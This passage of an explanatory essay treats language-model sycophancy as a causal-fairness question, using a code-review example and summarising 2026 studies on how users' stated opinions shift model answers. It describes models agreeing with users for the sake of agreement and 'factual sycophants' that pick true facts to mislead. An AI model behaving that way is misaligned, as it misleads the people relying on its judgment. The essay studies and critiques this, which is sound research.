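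The theorem concerns exact invariance, so it does not rule out models on which her belief has a very small effect. If she pastes a third entry for one patch in a hundred, the model that counts entries changes its answer on only about 1% of patches. The theorem also assumes a fixed causal graph, which her company can change. If the system automatically attaches the full code and test report, they no longer depend on her opinion, and a useful invariant model becomes possible.

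### How much a stated belief changes answers

Researchers have measured the effect of stated beliefs by giving models pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's opinion. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) sampled 500 prompts from each of three datasets: moral disputes from Reddit, pairs of answers to compare, and contested debate questions. It added either a sentence such as "It's certainly A" or its negation, "It's certainly not A", to each prompt. The study used twelve wordings, which varied in confidence and grammatical form, and tested six models available in spring 2026.

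The SWAY score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between how often the model chooses A when the user favours A and how often it does so when the user opposes A. A score of 0 means no difference, 0.3 means the model chooses A about twice as often when the user favours it, and 1 means ten times as often. On the moral disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often. When the models compared answers, the averages ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral.

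Mistral's average of 1.35 is partly an artefact of the formula, in which Bhalla and Gligorić add one millionth to each proportion to avoid dividing by zero. One wording scored 5.97, which corresponds to the model choosing A about 93% of the time in one condition and never when the user opposed A. That is a very large effect, but the size of the score reflects the added constant. The score implies a ratio of nearly a million, whereas a single choice of A when the user opposed it would have kept the ratio to 500 at most, because there were 500 prompts. Without that wording, Mistral's average falls to 0.93.

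Confident wording usually had more influence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared answers, the score was 0.05 for "Maybe it's A" and its negation, and 1.50 for "It's certainly A" and its negation, more than 30 times as high. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06 because it leaned toward the user under some wordings and strongly against the user under others.

Even for a single wording, the SWAY score compares proportions across hundreds of prompts, so opposite changes can cancel. A model can therefore score zero without being invariant, although a high score does show that it is not invariant. A model that always gave the same answer would also score zero, so Bhalla and Gligorić checked that models still gave a mixture of answers after special instructions had reduced their scores.

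Their questions have no agreed answers, so the scores do not show whether opinions made the models less accurate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, used 12,165 yes-or-no questions with known answers, taken from Chinese web searches. They asked each question without an opinion, with "I think the answer is Yes", and with "I think the answer is No". Two further prompts told the models not to defer. Across all five prompts, they collected 364,941 responses from three models, each tested with and without writing out its reasoning first. The models could reply "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The table gives the percentage of correct replies, and its last column is the right-opinion figure minus the wrong-opinion figure.

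| Model | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Right opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 53.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning | 61.3 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.7 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 9.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 44.3 | 42.1 | 52.7 | 10.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning | 62.8 | 63.0 | 73.1 | 10.1 |

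The last column is closest to the definition, which compares one belief with another rather than with no stated belief. By this measure, reasoning made Qwen and DeepSeek depend more on the user's opinion and made little difference to Doubao.

Many of DeepSeek's individual answers without reasoning changed, although a difference of 0.7 points makes it look almost invariant. When the user stated a wrong opinion, 12.1% of the answers that had been correct without an opinion became wrong, and another 18.4% became "uncertain". The overall share of correct answers fell by only 4.1 points because other answers became correct. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 100 questions, an average of 6.6% of the correct answers became wrong and 8.2% became "uncertain".

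Stating an opinion also had effects unrelated to its content. In answers given without reasoning, a user's wrong "no" reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 9.2 points on questions whose true answer was yes, but a wrong "yes" increased accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points on questions whose true answer was no. Both opinions therefore shifted answers toward "no".

*THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect question by question. It calculates how strongly a model favors the answer that agrees with the user, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, and calls the difference the "belief push". This detects shifts too small to change the answer, but the paper reports the average push, so opposite shifts can still cancel. *SyPS* (2026) compares eight versions of each prompt, including some that express confidence, hesitation or emotional pressure.

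### From the stated belief to the belief

These experiments measure the effect of S, the stated belief. The researchers wrote the opinions themselves, so nobody had to hold them. To estimate the effect of B, the belief itself, we also need to know how often people state their beliefs and in what words. Suppose 40% of users who have an opinion state it in the words Liu and colleagues used, and the rest write the same prompt whatever they believe. The 14.9-point difference for Qwen with reasoning would then imply that belief has an effect of about 6 points. The SWAY results suggest that the effect would be smaller if most users wrote "maybe". It could be larger if users' beliefs also influenced which questions they asked or which documents they attached.

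The effect of S may not be specific to the user's belief either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift toward an answer asserted in the prompt, whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's opinion. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models sided with the source more often than with the user. An experiment on the engineer's comment therefore needs a third prompt that includes the same claim about the patch without attributing it to her. If this prompt changes the answer just as much, the model is responding to the claim regardless of who made it.

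## Which influences of belief on the answer should be permitted

Total-effect invariance forbids the engineer's belief from influencing the model's answer in any way, which is too strict for some questions. If a colleague asks the model whether the engineer thinks the patch is correct, the right answer depends only on her belief. As with the Berkeley admissions figures, the mathematics does not determine which causal routes to forbid, so the decision about each one needs its own argument.

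| Route from her belief to the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model agrees with her for the sake of agreeing | Forbidden |
| Her belief affects how she words the request | Permitted if she asks a different question |
| Her belief affects the tone and detail of the reply | Permitted unless the choice of facts misleads |
| The question is about her belief | Required |
| Her belief changes the facts in question | Required |
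| Her belief is evidence about the patch | Disputed |

### Agreement for its own sake

Suppose the model has found signs of the bug, the engineer writes "looks fine to me", and the model approves the patch because its training rewarded agreement. A fairness definition should forbid this influence of her belief on the answer. The model would have rejected the same patch if she had disliked it, so she learns nothing new from its approval.

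Flattery is hard to distinguish from the use of an engineer's opinion as evidence, because both move the answer toward her view. But evidence should count for more when it comes from a more reliable person, while flattery need not depend on reliability. If the model's own evidence is right 90% of the time, it should reverse its verdict when an engineer who is right 95% of the time disagrees, and ignore one who is right 50% of the time. Flattery may also explain less than it seems to, since *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models follow a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader will see the answer.

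### Wording that changes the question

An engineer who trusts the patch may ask "Does this fix the timeout?", while one who doubts it may ask "Can this crash?" Because the questions differ, comparing the two answers does not show whether either defers to the engineer's belief. The true answer to both may be yes, but the first "yes" would leave the engineer thinking the patch is fine even though it can crash. An auditor should therefore check what each reply implies about one fixed claim, that the patch is correct.

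The same question is often worded in different ways. Bhalla and Gligorić compared commands to consider a view with questions that suggested it. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers, confident commands produced a score of 1.83, meaning it chose an answer about 68 times as often when the user favoured it. Equally confident questions produced a score of 0.02. The model had the same two answers to choose between throughout, so there is no reason to permit this difference.

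Even a real change of question can keep people from learning something they need to know. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research on people who search the web for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". They get results that match their suspicion and do not notice that they slanted the query. Likewise, an engineer who asks only about the timeout will learn only about the timeout. The model should answer her question and also mention the crash.

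### Tone and detail

The model may need to explain the bug step by step if the engineer believes the patch is correct, while one line may be enough if she already suspects the bug. Both replies make the same claim. Total-effect invariance applies to the claim and not to its tone or length, so it already permits her belief to affect how much the model explains.

The choice of details can mislead even when every sentence is true. The model might tell a confident engineer about the tests that the patch passes and tell a doubtful one about the crash. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chatbot of this kind. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of data, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time, and shares one. An impartial chatbot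 picks at random, while a "factual sycophant" picks whichever true item best supports the user's stated opinion. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy and counted the users who became 99% sure of the false answer. This happened significantly more often with a sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts than with an impartial one, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Warning users made it less common but did not prevent it. Selective truths misled warned users more than invented facts did, probably because selection is harder to detect. Because the users were simulated and their settings chosen arbitrarily, the result shows that true statements can mislead a perfect reasoner, but not how often they mislead engineers.

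The model may therefore adapt the tone, order and length of its answer to the engineer's belief, but whatever she believes, it should include any fact that would change a sensible reader's verdict, such as the crash.

### Questions whose true answer depends on her belief

A release manager may ask which patches the engineer will approve tonight. This question is about the engineer's beliefs, so a human simulator is the right tool for it. Other questions depend on both her belief and the patch. When the patch is faulty, the truthful answer to "Is the engineer mistaken about this patch?" is yes if she believes it is correct and no if she believes it is faulty. A model that calls the patch faulty whatever she believes must still change its answer to this question when her belief changes.

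The labeler's belief can also change the fact being asked about. Suppose she ships every patch she believes is correct and holds back the rest. One patch would bring the service down, and someone asks whether the service will stay up tonight. If she trusts the patch, the service fails, and a truthful model must answer "no". If she doubts it, the service stays up, and the model must answer "yes". A truthful model therefore fails total-effect invariance, because its answer changes with her belief.

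A model that agrees with the labeler passes the criterion. She expects the service to stay up either way, because she has either shipped a patch she trusts or held back one she doubts. The model therefore answers "yes" in both cases, and the criterion accepts it while rejecting the truthful model. The original question, whether the patch is correct, did not have this problem. Before using the criterion, an auditor should check whether the true answer is a causal descendant of the labeler's belief and, if it is, permit the causal path through the true answer.

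The model's prediction may itself change what she does. If it warns her that the service will fail, she may hold the patch back, which would make the warning false. A conditional answer such as "If you ship this patch, the service will go down" avoids this because its truth doesn't depend on what she believes. The model can therefore satisfy total-effect invariance and still warn her.

### The case for using her belief as evidence

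The engineer's comment may be the only information the model has about what happened on her machine. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence.

How much should the model move? Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simple rule for people who learn each other's *credences*, or degrees of belief. If one person gives a claim probability p and the other gives it probability q, both should move to

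pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

In the patch example, the model's accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the engineer's accuracy of 80% to odds of 4 to 1. The rule multiplies the two odds when the model and engineer agree, and divides the model's odds by the engineer's when they disagree. If both judge the patch faulty, the odds that it is faulty are 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. If only the model classifies it as faulty, the odds are 9 to 4, a probability of 0.692. These are also the exact Bayesian answers, because half of all patches are correct and the two make independent errors.

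When the model and the engineer agree, the multiplicative rule gives a credence higher than either started with, which Easwaran and colleagues call "synergy". Averaging cannot produce this effect. If the model's credence is 0.9 and the engineer's is 0.8, the average is 0.85, so the model would become less confident on learning that a competent engineer agreed with it. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the multiplicative rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

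Log loss measures the benefit. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that ignores the engineer always reports 0.9 for its own verdict and has an expected loss of 0.325 nats. A model that pools the two opinions has an expected loss of 0.252 nats overall, with 0.124 on the 74% of patches where the opinions agree and 0.617 on the 26% where they conflict. Averaging the two opinions gives 0.326 nats, slightly worse than ignoring the engineer.

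Pooling leaves the model's verdicts unchanged here, but it shows which ones are worth rechecking. The pooled model is wrong on 2.7% of patches when the engineer agrees and on 31% when she does not, whereas a model that ignores her assigns a 10% chance of error to both groups. With weaker evidence, pooling also improves the verdicts. If the model alone were right only 70% of the time, pooling would raise accuracy by ten points.

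Attempts to stop models from deferring can also make them ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open-weight models on four datasets. After a correct answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the model received evidence for the right one, either in a reference note or as the user's own claim. Training the models to resist unsupported objections made them yield less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when given the evidence in either form. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, the rate of yielding fell by 32.9 points, but the share of mistakes corrected fell by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 points with the user's claim.

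Bhalla and Gligorić take a stricter view of bare opinions. The sentences they added to prompts contain no argument and no new facts, so they treat any resulting change in the answer as a response to social pressure. This is reasonable for their questions, because a stranger's certainty about a Reddit dispute adds little when the model has read the same post. It is less reasonable when the opinion comes from an engineer who is right 80% of the time and has tried the patch herself.

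The two views differ over whether the speaker has evidence that the model lacks. Suppose the engineer's opinion rests entirely on the test report, which the model already used to reach odds of 9 to 1. Her agreement then adds nothing, and a model that multiplies its odds by 4 will report 97% confidence when it is right 90% of the time. Easwaran and colleagues offer their rule only as a heuristic and modify it for people who share background knowledge. So even if we permit this route, her belief should affect the answer only to the extent that it reflects evidence the model lacks.

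### The case for forbidding it

Pooling can lead the engineer to count her own opinion twice. Suppose both she and the model think the patch is faulty, and the model reports the pooled odds of 36 to 1, which already include her opinion. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies it by her own odds of 4 to 1 and gets 144 to 1. She then thinks the chance of error is 0.7%, when it is 2.7%.

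The mistake is worse when the model and the labeler disagree. The model's output is then 9 to 4 in favor of its own verdict, and these odds already take her opinion into account. She combines them with her own odds of 4 to 1 for the opposite verdict and concludes that she is probably right.

| | Correct odds | Her odds after an independent report | Her odds after a pooled report |
|---|---|---|---|
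| They agree | 36 to 1 for their verdict | 36 to 1 for their verdict | 144 to 1 for their verdict |
| They conflict | 9 to 4 for the model | 9 to 4 for the model | 16 to 9 for her |

After an independent report, she follows the model whenever they disagree and judges 90% of patches correctly. After a pooled report, she never changes her mind, so her accuracy stays at 80%. The pooled report is more accurate than the independent one, but it doesn't improve her verdicts.

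Economists call this error *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the loss it causes, which disappears when the AI's evidence does not overlap with the human's. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that this neglect can make a person less accurate as the AI gets better. If she trusts the AI fully, this can happen once she has more than half of its evidence, because a stronger AI gives her more to count twice. A fully rational engineer would avoid the problem by recognising that the pooled report already included her opinion and adopting the report unchanged.

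*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists made this mistake, treating AI predictions as independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

Too little trust can offset double counting. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight they should have. An engineer who scaled down the model's log-odds by the same factor would treat a pooled 36 to 1 as about 2.8 to 1 and end up at 11 to 1, well short of the correct figure. She would also keep her own opinion whenever the model disagreed with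 her, whichever report she received. The study provides little evidence about double counting itself, because the overlap between human and AI was too small to estimate it well.

Training is another reason for caution. Copying the engineer's comment matches her labels perfectly, so a model trained on those labels learns to follow the comment completely instead of weighing it as 4-to-1 evidence. Learning the right weight would require information about how often she is wrong, which her labels do not contain.

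### Circular updating

The error can repeat within a conversation. Suppose the engineer tells the model that her odds are now 144 to 1, and the model treats this as new testimony. It multiplies by its own 9 to 1 and reports 1,296 to 1. She multiplies that by her 144 to 1 and reaches 186,624 to 1, although nobody has looked at the patch since the first round.

Batista and Griffiths analyse an extreme case, in which the chatbot contributes no evidence of its own. A person has seen some data, d₀, and holds a probability p(h | d₀) for each hypothesis h. She picks a hypothesis h* with these probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the real world, and over many rounds she would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example d₁ from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if she were right. She doesn't know this and updates by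 Bayes' rule as usual. Her expected new belief is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / p(d₁ | d₀)] × p(d₁ | d₀) = p(h | d₀),

where the sum runs over possible examples d₁. The first p(d₁ | d₀) is the probability that she assigns to the example, and the second is the probability that the chatbot produces it. They are equal because she chose h* according to her own beliefs, so they cancel. On average, her belief does not move. But if the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the same h*, she becomes more and more certain of h*, whether or not it is true.

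The patch figures show how both can happen at once. Suppose many engineers look at a faulty patch and each thinks it is 80% likely to be correct. Following the model's assumption, 80% of them say "correct" and 20% say "faulty". The chatbot then invents an inspection result for each engineer, which is favourable 90% of the time for those who said "correct" and 10% of the time for those who said "faulty". The 74% of engineers who get a favourable result become 97% confident in the patch, while the other 26% fall to 31%. Their average confidence is still 80%, but 74% of them are now almost certain that a faulty patch is correct, compared with 10% after a genuine inspection.

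The assumption that people state hypotheses in proportion to their confidence matters, because if every engineer instead stated the view she found more likely, all of them would say "correct", and their average confidence would rise from 80% to 91% without any evidence.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which does not. The table shows four of the five groups. In the fifth group, which used a chatbot instructed to be agreeable, 11.8% found the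 rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences, 8.4% against 14.1%, was not statistically significant. More people dropped out before giving a final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), which may have affected the confidence figures.

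The experiment is good evidence that people do not correct for examples chosen to suit their beliefs. It is less direct evidence against pooling, because a pooling model adds evidence of its own and the participants received examples, not probabilities. The stakes were also low, and an engineer who will have to repair a broken service may be more careful.

### Reporting both answers

The model could give two figures: "From my own evidence, there is a 90% chance that the patch is faulty. Taking your opinion into account, I would say 69%." Only the first figure should satisfy total-effect invariance. The engineer can combine the first with her own opinion or use the second unchanged.

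Which figure is more useful depends on who reads it. The engineer knows her own opinion, so she needs the independent one. A release manager who will see only the figure, and not the engineer's verdict, needs the pooled one. If the manager sees both her verdict and the pooled figure, he may count her opinion twice, so the independent figure is safer.

Reporting two figures can also lead to new errors. An engineer who treated both as separate evidence would multiply 9, 36 and 4 when everyone agreed and reach 1,296 to 1. Calculating the pooled figure also requires knowing how reliable she is. And the independent figure may not be independent, because her comment may influence both figures if the model has read it. Running the model without the comment prevents this, but a human simulator could still present a guess at her opinion as its own evidence.

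One of Bhalla and Gligorić's methods resembles this compromise. Before its final answer, the model states what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite and what it would say if it ignored the user's assumption. On debate questions, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score under the most confident wording from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence when they added it to the prompt, but the method pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user. Because the method aims for a final answer that a bare opinion does not affect, it is a way to get the independent figure rather than the pooled one.

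When the model can describe its evidence, it can give something more useful than either figure. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack, which reduces overlap and can improve joint accuracy even if the AI becomes no more accurate. For the patch, the model could give the engineer the input that makes it crash. She can run it on her own machine without deciding how much to trust the model or whether it has already counted her opinion. If the model's suspicion rests on a pattern in the code that it cannot put into words, it can only give her a probability.

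## Path-specific effects: blocking some influences and keeping others

Suppose the engineer doubts a patch and orders an extra test, which crashes. The model reads the crash log and rejects the patch. If she had trusted the patch, she would not have ordered the test, and the model might have approved the patch. In that case her belief changed the answer, so the model fails total-effect invariance, even though the log is sound evidence that any reviewer should use. A path-specific definition can allow her belief to affect the answer through the test but not through her comment.

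### Direct and indirect effects at Berkeley

The Berkeley admissions figures are the usual example for introducing path-specific definitions. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, draw three causal paths from an applicant's sex to the university's decision. On the direct path, the university treats a woman differently from a man who has the same qualifications and applies to the same department. The other two paths run through qualifications and through choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the path through department choice as fair, so only part of the effect of sex on admission needs to be removed.

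To measure the direct path alone, we have to ask how a woman would have fared if the university had treated her as a man but she had still applied to the department she chose as a woman. Let D be the department and R the result, and leave qualifications aside. R(man, D(woman)) is a *nested counterfactual*, because the counterfactual choice D(woman) sits inside the counterfactual result. Sex takes one value along the direct path and another along the path through the department. The two effects are

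direct effect = E[R(man, D(woman))] − E[R(woman)]

indirect effect = E[R(man)] − E[R(man, D(woman))],

and they add up to the total effect, E[R(man)] − E[R(woman)].

In an invented example, a lenient department admits 60% of men and 50% of women, and a strict one admits 20% of each. The lenient department gets applications from 70% of the men and 30% of the women, and the rest apply to the strict one. Overall, the university admits 48% of men and 29% of women. If each department admitted women at the rate it admits men, and women still applied where they do now, the university would admit 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of women. So 3 points of the 19-point gap are direct, and 16 come from the choice of department.

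Chiappa and Gillam turn this into a criterion for individuals called *path-specific counterfactual fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had her sex been different only along the unfair paths.

### The formula for the patch

In the patch example, let T be the record of any extra test the engineer orders. Her belief B now reaches the answer A along two paths, B → S → A through her comment and B → T → A through the test. Suppose she writes the comment before the test runs, so that T does not affect S. A model has *path-specific invariance* with respect to the comment if

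A(S(b'), T(b)) = A(S(b), T(b))

for every review and every pair of beliefs b and b'. On the left, her comment is the one she would write if she believed b', while the test record is the one that would exist if she believed b. Averaging the left side minus the right over many reviews gives the size of the forbidden effect.

Suppose she orders the test only when she doubts a patch, and the test exposes a crash in 60% of faulty patches. The table gives the chance that a model approves a faulty patch. We assume this chance is the same for every faulty patch.

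| | "Looks fine to me" | "This looks broken" |
|---|---|---|
| No crash on record | 50% | 30% |
| Crash on record | 0% | 0% |

If she trusts the patch, the model approves it 50% of the time. If she doubts it, the model approves it 0.4 × 30% = 12% of the time, so her doubt lowers the approval rate by 38 percentage points in total. Changing only the comment lowers the rate from 50% to 30%, so 20 of those points come through the forbidden path and the other 18 through the permitted one.

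The split depends on which path we change first. If we change the test record first, the approval rate falls from 50% to 20%, and the comment accounts for only the last 8 points. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give both decompositions and call the direct effects "pure" and "total". An auditor who reports the size of a forbidden effect should say whether it is pure or total. Exact invariance avoids the ambiguity because the equation must hold for both test records.

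### Removing the forbidden effect

Researchers have proposed two ways to make a predictor satisfy such a criterion. According to Chiappa and Gillam, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) estimate the path-specific effect while they fit the model and constrain it to a small range. To make a prediction, they average over all the variables that the attribute affects along unfair paths, instead of using the person's recorded values. Chiappa and Gillam keep the recorded values but remove the part that the attribute contributed along those paths.

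The engineer in the earlier example writes one line per crash, plus three lines of complaint if she believes the patch is faulty. Suppose she believes this and writes five lines. A model that averages replaces her comment with the typical comment for such a patch, so if similar patches crash once on average, it estimates one crash. A model that corrects subtracts the three lines of complaint and estimates two crashes, the number she saw.

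The correction follows the three steps of an ordinary counterfactual, except that it sets the belief to a baseline value only along the forbidden arrows. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. If each line of comment lowers the model's score for the patch by 0.2, the three-line complaint lowers it by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the correction adds 0.6 back.

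Chiappa and Gillam's objection to the rival method is sound, because averaging discards everything particular to this comment. But the correction requires the developers to know the figure of three, which a regression can overestimate, as we saw with counterfactual fairness.

The choice of baseline also matters more for belief than Chiappa and Gillam's examples suggest. If the developers correct every comment to what the reviewer would write about a patch she trusts, the answer no longer depends on her belief, but the model treats every patch as though its reviewer had approved it. A comment that reports crashes and gives no verdict is a better baseline.

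### When data can reveal a path-specific effect

Nobody ever observes a nested counterfactual in a human subject. To learn D(woman) for an applicant, we need her to be a woman, and to learn the direct effect of being a man, we need her to be a man. Robins and colleagues call such quantities *cross-world* counterfactuals. Under strong assumptions, one can still calculate their averages from ordinary records:

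P(R(man, D(woman)) = r)
= Σ P(R(man, d) = r | D(woman) = d) P(D(woman) = d)
= Σ P(R(man, d) = r) P(D(woman) = d)
= Σ P(R = r | man, d) P(D = d | woman),

where each sum runs over the departments d. The first step is elementary probability. The last needs there to be no hidden common causes, so that the admission rate among men who applied to a department equals the rate if we had sent men there. The middle step assumes that an applicant's chances in department d as a man are unrelated to the department she would choose as a woman. This is the cross-world assumption, and no experiment on sex and department could test it.

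Robins and colleagues show how it can fail with two imaginary studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In a randomized trial, patients receive the drug or a placebo and can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug, and they have no clinic. We want to know how much the clinic would help if people took the drug as they do outside the trial. People who readily accept treatment are more likely to buy the drug and to use the clinic if they have one. But no one is in both situations, so the two studies together don't determine the answer, even though each looks free of confounding by itself.

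The same can happen with the engineer. If she is thorough, she may order extra tests even for patches she trusts and write detailed objections to patches she doubts. T(b) and S(b') would then be related, but each recorded review shows what she did under only one belief.

The cross-world problem mostly disappears with the model, because an auditor can put the doubtful comment and the existing test record into one prompt. She still has to guess what that comment would have said.

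### The comment as a recanting witness

So far we have forbidden the whole path through the engineer's comment. But if her opinion can count as evidence about what she saw, part of that path should be permitted, which makes the path only partially fair. Oneto and Chiappa mention that such paths can exist but set them aside for simplicity.

Let I be what the model infers about the patch from her comment, and let P be the pull toward agreeing with her. The path through the comment forks into B → S → I → A, which carries testimony, and B → S → P → A, which carries pressure. To measure the pressure alone, we need

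A(I(S(b)), P(S(b'))),

where the comment says one thing on the first branch and something else on the second. S is therefore a *recanting witness*, a variable through which a permitted and a forbidden path both run. Changing the comment changes both branches together.

A simple example proves that no collection of prompts and answers of this kind can separate testimony from pressure. Suppose two models each start with odds of 9 to 1 that there is a bug, based on their own evidence. Both multiply those odds by 4 if the engineer agrees and divide them by 4 if she disagrees. The whole adjustment is testimony in one model and pressure in the other.

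| Comment on each branch | Testimony model | Pressure model |
|---|---|---|
| "This looks broken" on both | 97% faulty | 97% faulty |
| "Looks fine to me" on both | 69% faulty | 69% faulty |
| "Looks fine to me" as testimony, "This looks broken" as pressure | 69% faulty | 97% faulty |

An auditor can produce only the first two rows, where the two models have identical values. The forbidden effect is the difference between the last two rows, which is zero for one model and 28 points for the other. More data would not help the auditor tell the models apart, since they give the same answer to every prompt.

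Recanting witnesses are common in medicine. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether good prenatal care reduces preterm births by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Earlier analyses had suggested that good care made preterm birth more likely through its effect on preeclampsia. One possible explanation is that good care also leads women to stop smoking, and withdrawal may worsen preeclampsia. Smoking affects preterm birth both through preeclampsia and in other ways, so it is the recanting witness. Bai and colleagues hold smoking at the level it would have under good care and measure only the path that avoids it. This works because the remaining path is worth measuring. In the patch example, however, testimony and pressure both go through the comment, so excluding the comment would remove both.

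### Splitting the comment into parts

Robins and colleagues develop a different remedy that Robins and Richardson introduced in 2010. They replace the treatment with separate components, each responsible for some of the paths, and draw an *expanded graph* in which each component is its own variable. For example, suppose nicotine raises blood pressure and the other contents of cigarette smoke damage the heart directly. Ordinary smokers always get both, but a nicotine-free cigarette would deliver only the other contents. A trial could then measure the effect that does not run through blood pressure. No one would need to be a smoker and a non-smoker at once, so the question is no longer cross-world.

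To do this with the comment, we need prompts that carry testimony without pressure and the reverse.

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No testimony | No comment | "I haven't looked at it, but I really hope it's fine" |
| Testimony | "An equally experienced reviewer ran it and thinks it's fine" | "I ran it and it looks fine to me" |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of pressure with the testimony held fixed. The comparison is valid only if each part acts along its own branch. If the model gives more weight to the other reviewer than to the engineer, changing the speaker also changes the effect of the testimony. If the model treats the mention of another reviewer as a hint about what the engineer thinks, some pressure remains.

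### Changing who holds the opinion

Atwell and colleagues come close to this design in their BASIL experiments. They asked models for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The models forecast how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows average changes in log-odds toward the stated opinion.

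| Model | Third party's opinion instead of none | User's opinion instead of third party's | User's opinion instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

If we treat the effect of a third party's opinion as testimony and the added effect of attributing that opinion to the user as pressure, the smallest Llama responded only to pressure. Attributing the opinion to the user multiplied its odds by about 3.2, assuming natural logarithms. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to testimony, and the same change multiplied its odds by only 1.08.

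These figures are rough. The first two columns should add up to the third, but for Phi-4 they add up to 0.384 instead of 0.294, perhaps because the averages cover different questions. The smallest Llama's response to the user fell from 1.163 to 0.350 when Atwell and colleagues sampled five estimates per question instead of one. They also warn that mentioning a third party's opinion without a dissenting view may suggest that the user shares that opinion. The middle column would then understate the pressure. It could also overstate the pressure if a model has evidence that the user knows more about the question than a stranger does.

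Atwell and colleagues also compare each answer with the probability that Bayes' rule implies, given the model's other estimates. That calculation includes the evidence in the prompt but leaves out the user's opinion, even though they begin from the premise that the opinion is evidence. We therefore cannot use their measure of error to determine how much testimony a model should accept.

Their fine-tuning of the smallest Llama gave the most encouraging result for separation. They trained it on 600 of its own answers, chosen because they agreed best with Bayes' rule. The extra response to the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the response to a third party rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The model's answers came to depend much less on who held the opinion and much more on the opinion itself. The two responses can therefore move in opposite directions, at least in this very small model, though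 the larger response to a third party may not be an improvement.

### Changing how well supported the claim is

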